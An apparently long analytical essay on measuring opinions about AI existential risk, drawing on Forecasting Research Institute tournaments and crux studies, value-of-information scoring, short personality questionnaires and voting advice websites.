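AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, earlier than either superforecasters or experts had expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

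Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. A forecaster's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so these results give little reason to think the experts are closer to the truth about extinction.

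Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging the risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, and the typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. Such questions are a poor test of who understands a fast-changing technology, because they favour people who expect things to stay the same.

### Eight weeks of argument

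In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 people whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, some recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

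The method, adversarial collaboration, requires opponents to describe each other's position fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. Participants debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, so Karger's later figure of 50 to 100 hours fits the sceptics better.

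The forecasters all used the same definition of existential catastrophe, which was either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI systems permanently ruled over billions of people would be disempowerment, but it would not necessarily meet this definition.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

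Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stopped short of it, so their estimate dropped even though they may have been no less afraid of losing control.

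Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups didn't understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different views of how the world works in general.

There is moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to the two groups misunderstanding each other. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group would have written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and would require many things to go wrong. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought alignment was technically difficult and that competition would make developers careless.

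A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list omitted one of the concerned side's arguments, that *survival* requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, it is hard to believe that a missing argument like this accounts for a gap between 0.12% and 20%.

### Why events before 2030 settle so little

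The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. The researchers turned 33 into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions that people studied for about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

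A made-up case helps explain why the figure is so low. Suppose an engineer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and an economist puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that testers will find such an AI by 2030.

| | Engineer's estimate | Economist's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If testers find it (20% likely) | 40% | 3% | 37 points |
| If they don't (80% likely) | 15% | 0.5% | 14.5 points |

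The average future gap is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 14.5 = 19 points, the same as today, because a consistent person's present estimate is already the average of what they would believe in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect it to bring them closer together on average, however much it would change each person's estimate. The same holds for the institute's measure of disagreement, which comes from information theory.

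A near-term event can therefore be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the event is. In the tournament, worried and unworried forecasters had often agreed about what would happen in the near term.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer other reasons. There may be better cruxes that nobody thought of, and 2100 is a long way from 2030. A sceptic at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to move far, because if they had more than a one in ten chance of rising above 1%, their average would already be above 0.1%. The researchers also didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together.

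People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that "avoid being shut down" could mean that an AI rents space from several cloud companies and restarts copies of itself, or that it breaks into secure computing centres. A worried person may picture the break-in, while an unworried person may picture the AI renting space.

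The best cruxes for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics would learn more from the development of lethal technologies and from AI systems that did real harm while seeking power. Some popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes.

A strong question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though it could be conformity. Either way, a person's peer group may be a good guide to their estimate, as the wide gap between organisations in Bensinger's survey also suggests.

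*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* objects that the study measures how much of the disagreement each crux explains but gives readers little to improve their own understanding of the world. Any short set of questions has the same limitation.

### What did divide the groups

The groups' medians differed enormously on some questions and hardly at all on others.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
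|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups were nearly sure that it would exist by 2100, but their dates for AI becoming the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Asking when AI will be able to do most jobs could therefore miss the most important disagreement about timelines here, which is how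 long AI would take to gain power once it is that capable.

The displacement question is also ambiguous. The same commenter asked whether it would cover people who defer to AI advisers that really serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Someone who counts these cases as displacement could give an early date and be happy about it.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four beliefs behind the gap in risk:

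- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Dahlgren's questions cover the first reasonably well, although she doesn't ask about AI that *far* surpasses people. Her threat-model question touches on the second, but it is about which danger is greater, not how common dangerous goals will be. She has no question about the third. On the fourth, she asks how heavily governments should regulate, but not how well they will do it.

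More general attitudes also contributed to the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after cleverer ones, such as humans, arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict the future.

Readers of the summary disagreed about how much to make of this last difference. One suspected that the concerned group might trust long arguments only on this subject. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, which takes more steps than the sceptics' point that nothing like this has ever happened. The study can't settle this, because nearly all the sceptics were professional-standard generalist forecasters and nearly everyone in the concerned group worked on AI. Differences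 in training may explain some of what looks like a difference in worldview.

The low group's estimates were far below the concerned group's, but its members were not necessarily less alarmed, so calling them "unworried" would also be a mistake. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

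### How a deadline changes the disagreement

The groups' estimates were closest, at 30% and 40%, when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

This comparison changes both the period and the outcome. The question about 60% of people dying helps separate their effects because it keeps the 2100 deadline. The sceptics' median on that question was 1%, so counting mass death as well as near-extinction explains only a small part of the rise from 0.12% to 30%. The rest must come from the longer period, from counting lasting misery, or from both. The period probably matters a lot, since the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned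 group put most of theirs before 2100.

Whether two groups are closer on one question than another also depends on the scale. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups' forecasts were closer for 60% of people dying than for existential catastrophe. They were closer as a ratio, since the concerned group's median was 32 times the sceptics' for 60% of people dying and about 170 times for existential catastrophe. But the gap in percentage points was larger for 60% of people dying, at 31 compared with 20, so the groups would be farther apart on Dahlgren's plot.

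A question with a 2050 deadline, like Dahlgren's, leaves out what people fear will happen later, which can be a large part of their concern. Suppose a sceptic spreads a 30% risk evenly over a thousand years from 2023. Only 27 of those years come before 2050, so the sceptic's answer for 2050 would be 0.3 × 27 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.8%. For 2100 it would be 2.3%.

A question with a nearer deadline is still better for separating these two groups. Their forecasts for 2100 didn't overlap at all, while their medians over a thousand years were only ten points apart. But much of the difference at 2100 concerns *when* AI might do harm, and not only whether it ever will.

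A 2050 deadline is awkward because it falls just five years after the concerned group's median date for AI displacing people. A 2100 deadline allows for people with short timelines being wrong by a few decades, but it leaves out most of the sceptics' thousand-year horizon. Asking for the probability of disaster both by 2100 and over a much longer period would show who expects a late disaster and who expects none, but it would require an extra question.

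### Interviews designed to find informative questions

The institute's other large study tested a way of writing questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They wanted people from all four combinations of short or long timelines (divided at 30 years) and high or low risk estimates (divided at 10%). These combinations resemble the four types in the theoretical example above, but the experts were not evenly spread across them. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and the interviews suggested that short timelines and high risk estimates tended to go together. The researchers included the superforecasters to represent lower estimates.

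Each interview lasted about an hour. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then thought of events that would raise that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain date, often 2030. They chose the best event, revised their estimate as if it had happened, and repeated the process for two later dates. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the risk changes after a series of events. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top question.

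Most ideas were too vague to check, so a team rewrote them with precise criteria and ended up with 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration judged how informative the questions were. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 and later about 20 minutes on each of a smaller selection. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the selected questions.

### Value of information

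Suppose a person puts the risk of extinction at 10%. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that the risk is 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. When they learn whether the event happened, their estimate will either rise by 20 percentage points or fall by 5, so the expected size of the change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

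The *value of information* of a question is, roughly, how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It is low if the event would change the person's view a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code for the collaboration, includes an example with a value of zero. A forecaster gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people by 2030, but puts the risk of AI doom at 3% whether or not the attack happens.

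The institute doesn't use the expected change in points. If U is extinction and c is the event, its formula is

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

D(q, p) = q log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.222 bits if the event happens and 0.024 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits. This is the mutual information between the event and extinction, according to one person's beliefs.

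The institute then divides the result by the most that person could learn, which is what they would gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the maximum is 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 10% chance, so the event is worth about 14% of the maximum.

Dividing by the maximum makes the questions comparable between people with very different estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give two hypothetical cases, each with an event that has a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't, an expected change of 7.5 points. A sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if the event happened and 0.41% if it didn't, an expected change of just under 1 point. However, the sceptic's event is more informative relative to the most each person could learn, at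 about 9% of the maximum compared with 5% for the concerned person's.

### A ninefold advantage

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. Some of the scores were:

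| Question, shortened | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths, and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, the vote, free movement, internet access, housing or work | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Forecasting website | 0.28% |
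| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Forecasting website | 0.27% |

For questions with later dates, the advantage was elevenfold, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The ninefold figure is promising but uncertain, because it depends on eight people who all thought the risk was tiny, and one very high rating can dominate their average. McCaslin and colleagues note that one very strong opinion raised the score of the question about AI systems depriving people of basic rights. Purpose-built questions could also be expected to do better, because the websites' users had chosen questions that interested them rather than looking for signs of extinction. Even the best question provided only about a sixteenth of what an oracle could.

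The one-minute ratings were unreliable. The top-scoring question had failed this first screening, and the researchers added it back later. Another question, about AI making purchases autonomously, was a random pick from the bottom half, but the concerned experts later ranked it second among the questions for 2030. Anyone who chooses a short set of questions by quick impressions of how informative they look could easily discard the best ones.

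Superforecasters again preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts were more interested in AI's abilities and in whether alignment had succeeded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought extinction much more likely after a "warning shot", a frightening but limited disaster. Such an event would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also lower the risk by scaring governments into acting. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore revise their estimates of the risk in opposite directions after the same event, depending on how much they trust governments to respond.

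### Cruxes and locating questions

All these rankings measure how good a question is as a crux, meaning how much learning its outcome would change a person's mind about the future. A short set needs *locating questions*, where a listener can infer a lot about a person's other current views from their answer.

A question can be a strong crux but do little to distinguish one person's views from another's. In the example of the engineer and the economist, the discovery of an AI that avoids shutdown would double one estimate and triple the other, so the question is a strong crux for both. But both put the probability of that discovery at 20%, so a listener couldn't tell them apart by that answer alone.

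The question about AI depriving people of basic rights shows that a good crux can still leave two groups far apart. On average, the sceptical superforecasters thought that extinction would be 13 times as likely if this happened by 2030. That would raise their estimate from 0.25% to roughly 3%, still far below the experts' average of 17% before any such event.

By contrast, the year when AI will displace people as the main force shaping the future is a good locating question for these groups, whose median answers were four centuries apart. It is a poor crux for the next few years, because even a forecast of 2045 won't be proved right or wrong by 2030. Whether a person trusts long theoretical arguments may also be a good locating question, but no future event would settle it.

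Conditional forecasts can show how good a crux is, but finding out how well the answer to a question summarises a person's views requires surveying many people. The institute's lists of top cruxes therefore can't simply be used as a short questionnaire.

The search for cruxes does suggest one question that could help locate a person's views: "What would change your mind about the risk?" In both studies, concerned people and sceptics tended to give different kinds of answer, though the groups were small. The answers would be hard to score, but in conversation they could reveal more about how a person thinks than another probability would.

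The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel to follow AI forecasts over time, as part of the expert-panel work described in *About FRI*. In 2022, its superforecasters expected slower progress than its experts did. In the newer panel, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. Different people answered and the definition of AGI was stricter, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it fits the finding that people can agree on when capable AI will arrive and still disagree about the danger.

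A panel can also show whether the same person's forecasts change from one survey to the next, which a single tournament can't. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030. The institute could then ask its participants for new estimates and check whether they changed their minds by as much as they had predicted.

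## Short tests in psychology and politics

When psychologists shorten a questionnaire, they can usually give the same people both versions and see how well the short one reproduces the long one's results. Nobody can do this for AI risk yet, because there is no established long questionnaire. But personality tests and voting advice websites suggest what a short set of questions is likely to lose.

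### Five personality traits in ten items

Many psychologists describe personality by five broad traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. The most comprehensive test of them has 240 items and takes about 45 minutes. A popular shorter test, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items and takes about five minutes. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003), in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, introduced a test with ten items that takes about one minute.

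Their test has two items for each trait, one for each end. For extraversion, people rate from 1 to 7 how far they see themselves as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and how far as "reserved, quiet". Researchers reverse the second rating, so 3 becomes 5, and average it with the first to offset the habit of agreeing with everything. Someone who answers 6 and 3 scores (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5.

At the University of Texas, 1,813 students took both this test and the 44-item one, and 180 of them took the short test again six weeks later.

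| Trait | Correlation with the 44-item test | Correlation with the same test six weeks later | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Agreeableness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Emotional stability | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.72 | |

The short test's average correlation of 0.77 with the 44-item test is impressive, because two established tests with 60 and 100 items correlate with the 44-item test about as strongly. But Gosling and colleagues took some of their adjectives from the 44-item test, and the students filled in both forms in one session, so the figure is probably a little too high. The 240-item test, which the 180 students took six weeks after the short one, was a harder comparison. Its correlations with the short test ranged from 0.56 for openness to 0.68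 for conscientiousness.

Even a correlation of 0.77 leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. If the scores follow bell curves, the two tests put 78% of people on the same side of the average (73% for openness), compared with 50% by chance. Detecting change in one person is harder still. Judging by the retest correlations, a score on the short test has to move by about 1.5 standard deviations before a real change is the likely explanation. For the 44-item test, whose retest correlation was 0.80 after two weeks, the figure is about 1.2.

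### One long question or two short ones

Gosling and colleagues had first tried a test with only five items. Each contained two main descriptions of a trait and six more in brackets to clarify the meaning. Among 1,704 students, the average correlation with the 44-item test was 0.65, and the retest correlation after two weeks was 0.68. The ten-item test did better, and it took no longer because its items were much shorter.

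On AI risk, two plain questions may measure a person's position better than one question with a long definition added to avoid ambiguity, and may take no more time. However, different students took the two tests, and "reserved, quiet" needs much less explanation than "transformative AI".

Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.7, but Gosling and colleagues accepted the lower values in the table because they wanted the two items for each trait to cover different parts of it. With two items, alpha depends only on how strongly they correlate, and 0.40 means a correlation of just 0.25. Near-synonyms such as "warm" and "kind" would have raised alpha, but the test would then have measured less of what psychologists mean by agreeableness. Similarly, one question about sudden takeover and one about gradual loss of control might have a low alpha and still describe someone's view of disempowerment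 better than two questions about takeover.

A pilot study also found a problem with vocabulary. Students rated themselves on the usual names of the traits, and for four of them the ratings had correlations of 0.55 to 0.81 with the 44-item test. For "conscientious" the correlation was only 0.22. When people without training rated someone they knew, it was 0.36, but when the raters were familiar with the Big Five, it was 0.81. Questions that use "alignment" or "open weights" could easily have the same problem, and a trial among AI safety researchers wouldn't reveal it, because they already know the terms.

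### What a shorter test fails to predict

Psychologists measure traits largely because traits predict other things. Gosling and colleagues therefore compared how the ten-item and 44-item tests correlated with more than a dozen other measures, including depression, political views and taste in music. The pattern of correlations was very similar for both tests, but some correlations were much weaker with the ten-item test.

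| Relationship | 44 items | 10 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability and depression | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.47 |
| Openness and liking "reflective and complex" music | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Openness and being politically liberal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The shorter tests predicted depression almost as well as the 44-item test. But openness explained 18% of the variance in musical taste when measured with 44 items, 8% with ten and 3% with five. Random error can't account for most of this drop. If the retest correlations are a fair guide to reliability, error alone would have lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to about 0.37 on the ten-item test. The likelier cause is missing content, since the 44-item test puts more weight on fantasy, aesthetics and ideas. A study of musical taste that used the ten-item test would therefore underestimate how much personality matters.

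That mistake can lead researchers to credit a new variable with an effect that belongs to the badly measured one. Suppose fear of disempowerment has a true correlation of 0.5 with support for a slowdown and 0.6 with distrust of AI companies, and distrust has no influence of its own on support. Distrust will still have a correlation of 0.3 with support, because distrustful people tend to fear disempowerment.

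If a researcher could measure that fear perfectly and adjust for it, they would find that distrust has no effect. If the survey has only one question about disempowerment, with a reliability of 0.5, the adjustment is incomplete. Distrust then appears to have an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, while the apparent effect of fear falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With 500 respondents, the false effect of distrust would almost certainly be statistically significant. Averaging four such questions would reduce it to 0.08.

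### Errors in shortening a questionnaire

Some reviewers concluded from problems like these that psychologists shouldn't shorten tests at all. In *On the sins of short-form development*, Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) disagreed but wanted much higher standards. They identified two general errors that researchers make, which are assuming that a short form inherits the long form's validity (its ability to measure what it is meant to) and accepting weaker evidence for a test because it is short.

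Kleka and Soroko (2018), in *How to Avoid the Sins of Questionnaires Abridgement?*, list the nine specific errors that follow from these:

- developing a short form without validating it properly;
- not showing that it covers every factor in the original;
- not showing that it measures each factor reliably;
- not showing that it shares enough variance with the original when people take the two separately;
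- not showing that it reproduces the original's factor structure;
- keeping only broad factors, without showing that their narrower content survives;
- not testing the validity of each factor on new respondents;
- not showing that it classifies people accurately enough;
- not showing that the time saved is worth the loss of validity.

Most of these can't arise for Dahlgren's five questions, because there is no original to compare them with. This is a weakness of her set, since someone could use it for years without discovering that it leaves out half of what divides people.

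Several of the errors come from choosing items by how strongly they correlate with each other. This raises alpha, but as Kleka and Soroko explain, it discards items at the edge of the subject, so the short form may measure something narrower. In a long questionnaire on AI risk, questions about takeover, off switches and self-preservation would probably correlate most strongly. A researcher who kept the five best-correlated questions might therefore drop every question about openness and misuse.

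One alternative is a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many random selections of items, keeps the most successful and recombines them over many rounds. Passarelli (2024), in *Short and sweet*, compared it with the classical method on three questionnaires about self-compassion and feeling safe with other people. The classical method preserved internal reliability, while the genetic algorithm chose a more varied set of items and better preserved the correlations with other traits. Kleka and Soroko also describe how the psychologist Yarkoni used such an algorithm to replace eight questionnaires, totalling 2,019 items, with one of 181 items.

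Their own comparison, using a 30-item questionnaire and 519 people, slightly favoured item response theory. This method models how the probability of each answer changes along the scale, which shows where on the scale an item is most useful. A statement that AI developers should follow some safety rules would separate only the least worried people from the rest, since nearly everyone else would agree. A proposal to ban superintelligence would distinguish between people who are more worried. A short set needs questions that separate people at the points on the scale where its users are likely to differ, and those points are different for the public and for specialists.

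Researchers also disagree about whether a short form needs to be tested separately. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* argues that answers from the long form are probably good enough to evaluate the short one, because fatigue and item position should distort a long test more than a short one. This seems too optimistic for AI risk, since earlier questions may have shifted researchers' forecasts of automation in the AI Impacts surveys.

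### How voting websites match people with parties

Voting advice applications are websites that compare a voter's opinions with those of parties or candidates. The Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users when it went online in 1998 and over 9 million in 2023. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times during the 2025 federal election campaign.

*Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) describes a typical questionnaire made for the 2024 European Parliament elections. It has 30 political statements, each with five possible answers from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The project also recorded every party's answers and supported them with passages from party programmes or public statements. A website can then rank the parties by how close their answers are to the user's.

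Different reasonable measures of closeness can give different winners. In this made-up example, 1 means complete disagreement and 5 complete agreement.

| | Tax wealth more | Raise the minimum wage | Admit more refugees | Legalise cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Party A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Party B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Party C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The simplest method adds up the differences. Party A is 4 points from the user, B is 5 and C is 16, so the website recommends A. Another method uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which gives more weight to one large disagreement than to several small ones. The distances are then 4.0 for A, 2.6 for B and 8.0 for C, so the website recommends B. The simple method would also recommend B if the user counted cannabis double, because B would be 7 points away and A would be 8.

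Many websites also draw a two-dimensional map. Their designers assign each statement to an axis, reverse the answers to statements where agreement points the other way, and average the answers on each axis. Here the first two statements could form an economic axis and the last two a social one. The user is then at (3, 3), A at (3, 5), B at (3, 3.5) and C at (3, 3). C is the nearest party on the map, even though it disagrees with the user as strongly as possible on every statement.

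The example is extreme, because few people want higher taxes on wealth and also strongly oppose a higher minimum wage. A map works well if answers on the same axis usually go together, except for people whose answers don't. Dahlgren's plot avoids this problem by using one question per axis, but averaging several questions to reduce error would bring it back. A person who is sure of a gradual loss of control and equally sure that no sudden takeover will happen would then land in the middle, next to people who think each is about as likely as not.

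*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of research on voting, describes work with data from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website. Seemingly small decisions about which questions, distance measure and weights to use could substantially change the website's recommendations. Candidates could also improve their results by changing how they reported their positions.

### Different statements, different advice

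Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting aid applications and the effect of statement selection*, simulated 500,000 different sets of 36 statements to see how much the choice of statements matters. They tested every set on the opinions of the same random sample of Belgian voters. Many sets gave diverging voting advice, and some consistently favoured particular parties.

Part of this is due to chance. Suppose a voter agrees with one party on 60% of all issues and with another on 55%, and the two kinds of agreement are unrelated. A website that picks its statements at random can easily rank the wrong party first. The table also includes a clearer case, in which the voter agrees with the parties on 70% and 40% of issues.

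| Agreement with the two parties | Statements | Closer party ahead | Tie | Other party ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 36 | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| 60% and 55% | 5 | 44% | 25% | 32% |
| 70% and 40% | 36 | 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 70% and 40% | 5 | 75% | 15% | 9% |

So five statements are too few to choose between similar parties, but they are usually enough to identify the right one when the difference is large. Five questions about AI risk should likewise separate someone like Andreessen from someone like Sanders, though they might reveal little about how two safety researchers differ. Carefully chosen questions should work better than random ones.

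Bias is harder to deal with than luck. A questionnaire with many statements about the environment will match a voter more often with parties that share their views on the environment, even if the voter cares more about pensions. Adding more statements won't help if they have the same slant. Wording can also bias the answers. People give slightly more right-wing answers when a statement presents an issue in right-wing terms, even if they are very interested in politics.

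Designers take steps to limit these problems. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), the Smartvote team started with over 1,500 proposals for the 2019 Swiss federal elections. The team reduces such a collection to between 45 and 75 questions, aiming for clarity, neutrality and relevance, then asks academic experts and some users to check the draft. There is no record of a wider collection from which Dahlgren chose her set.

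To judge a Belgian website's advice to voters, Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, checked how often it matched them with the parties that should be close to them on a left–right scale. They found that its results resembled those of the scale. This is encouraging for short questionnaires, because a voter's place on one well-known axis evidently predicts much of what dozens of statements reveal. But AI risk has no equally familiar axis to check against, and the surveys of specialists suggest that a single axis wouldn't be enough.

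### Letting each answer choose the next question

An adaptive questionnaire can use fewer questions by skipping those whose answers are easy to guess. Suppose a person's position is one of 16 points on a scale, and each question asks whether they are above a certain point. Four fixed questions divide the scale into only five segments. If each question is chosen using the earlier answers, four are enough to find the exact point, because each one halves the possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

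This simple version is sensitive to mistakes. If people misread one question in ten, only 66% will answer all four correctly (0.9⁴), and a wrong answer to the first question permanently puts a person in the wrong half of the scale. A better program gives every position a probability and updates all of them after each answer. Later answers can then move the estimate back towards the person's actual position.

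On a voting website, the program also has to handle several subjects at once. It uses earlier users' answers to predict how the current user would respond to each remaining statement. If most people who want higher taxes on wealth also want a higher minimum wage, it can skip the minimum wage statement for a user who supports those taxes and ask about refugees instead. As *The New Mathematics of Democracy* explains, the designer has to balance how much information the website requests against how accurate its final recommendation is.

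Such a program would be hard to build for AI risk today. To identify which answers are predictable, it needs data from many people who have answered the full list of questions. It would also give different people different questions, so if earlier questions influence later answers, two people with the same beliefs could get different scores. Group averages would then be harder to compare than if everyone had answered the same five questions.

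Adaptive questioning also has less to offer here, because most questions about AI risk can be answered with a number instead of a yes or no. It is more useful in conversation, where nobody needs a computer or comparable scores.

### What carries over to AI risk

Gosling and colleagues' samples were more than ten times as large as most surveys of AI risk specialists, but a short form can be checked against a long one with far fewer than 1,800 people. The 2026 survey of leaders in existential risk had 59 respondents. With that many, a correlation of 0.77 between the two forms would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.86, which is precise enough to tell a good short form from a poor one.

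Finding the axes takes far more people, because it depends on many weaker correlations that a sample the size of Field's can measure only roughly. Psychologists had already found the axes of personality before anyone wrote a ten-item test. A researcher who wants a short test for AI risk would have to both find the axes and choose the questions, and finding the axes is a much larger job.

Personality words also keep their meanings longer than words about AI. People will probably understand "reserved, quiet" in 2040 much as they did in 2003, whereas some AI researchers already say that AGI exists. Because political issues change, Smartvote writes a new questionnaire for each election, but this makes scores from different elections harder to compare. A set of questions on AI risk could keep two or three fixed questions for tracking opinion and replace the others as the debate changes.

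Translation needs the same care as updating. An early Italian version of the ten-item personality test was inadequate, and researchers had to revise and retest it. Terms such as "disempowerment" and "open weights" are likely to be harder to translate than "anxious, easily upset", so researchers comparing countries shouldn't assume that a translated question measures the same belief.

Voting websites compare users with parties whose positions are on record, so users can understand their results without knowing anything about the scale. A test of views on AI risk could easily do the same. Well-known people in the AI debate could answer the same questions as everyone else and publish their reasons, as Audrey Tang did with Bensinger's snapshot. "You are closer to Christiano than to LeCun" would mean more to most people than a score of 0.4. The comparison would be fair only if those people had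 answered the questions themselves, because guessing their answers from old interviews would mix up definitions and dates that the questions are supposed to keep the same for everyone.

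## Building and testing a five-question set

Comparing two people's answers is fair and useful only if both people read the questions the same way and their answers reveal something about the rest of their views. Psychologists have a standard procedure for checking both conditions. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides it into nine steps, from defining the subject to testing the finished questionnaire.

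Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, followed this procedure to measure whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. They collected 1,429 items from earlier studies, cut them to 274, and asked seven experts which ones fitted their definition. They tested the best 106 on 607 people, kept 13, and then checked the structure of the 13-item scale with another 259 people.

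A set about AI risk could follow the same steps, except that its five questions should measure five different things. The 13 items measure two closely related things, so answers to them ought to agree. If answers to the five AI risk questions agreed closely, some of the questions would be redundant.

### From a purpose to a pool of items

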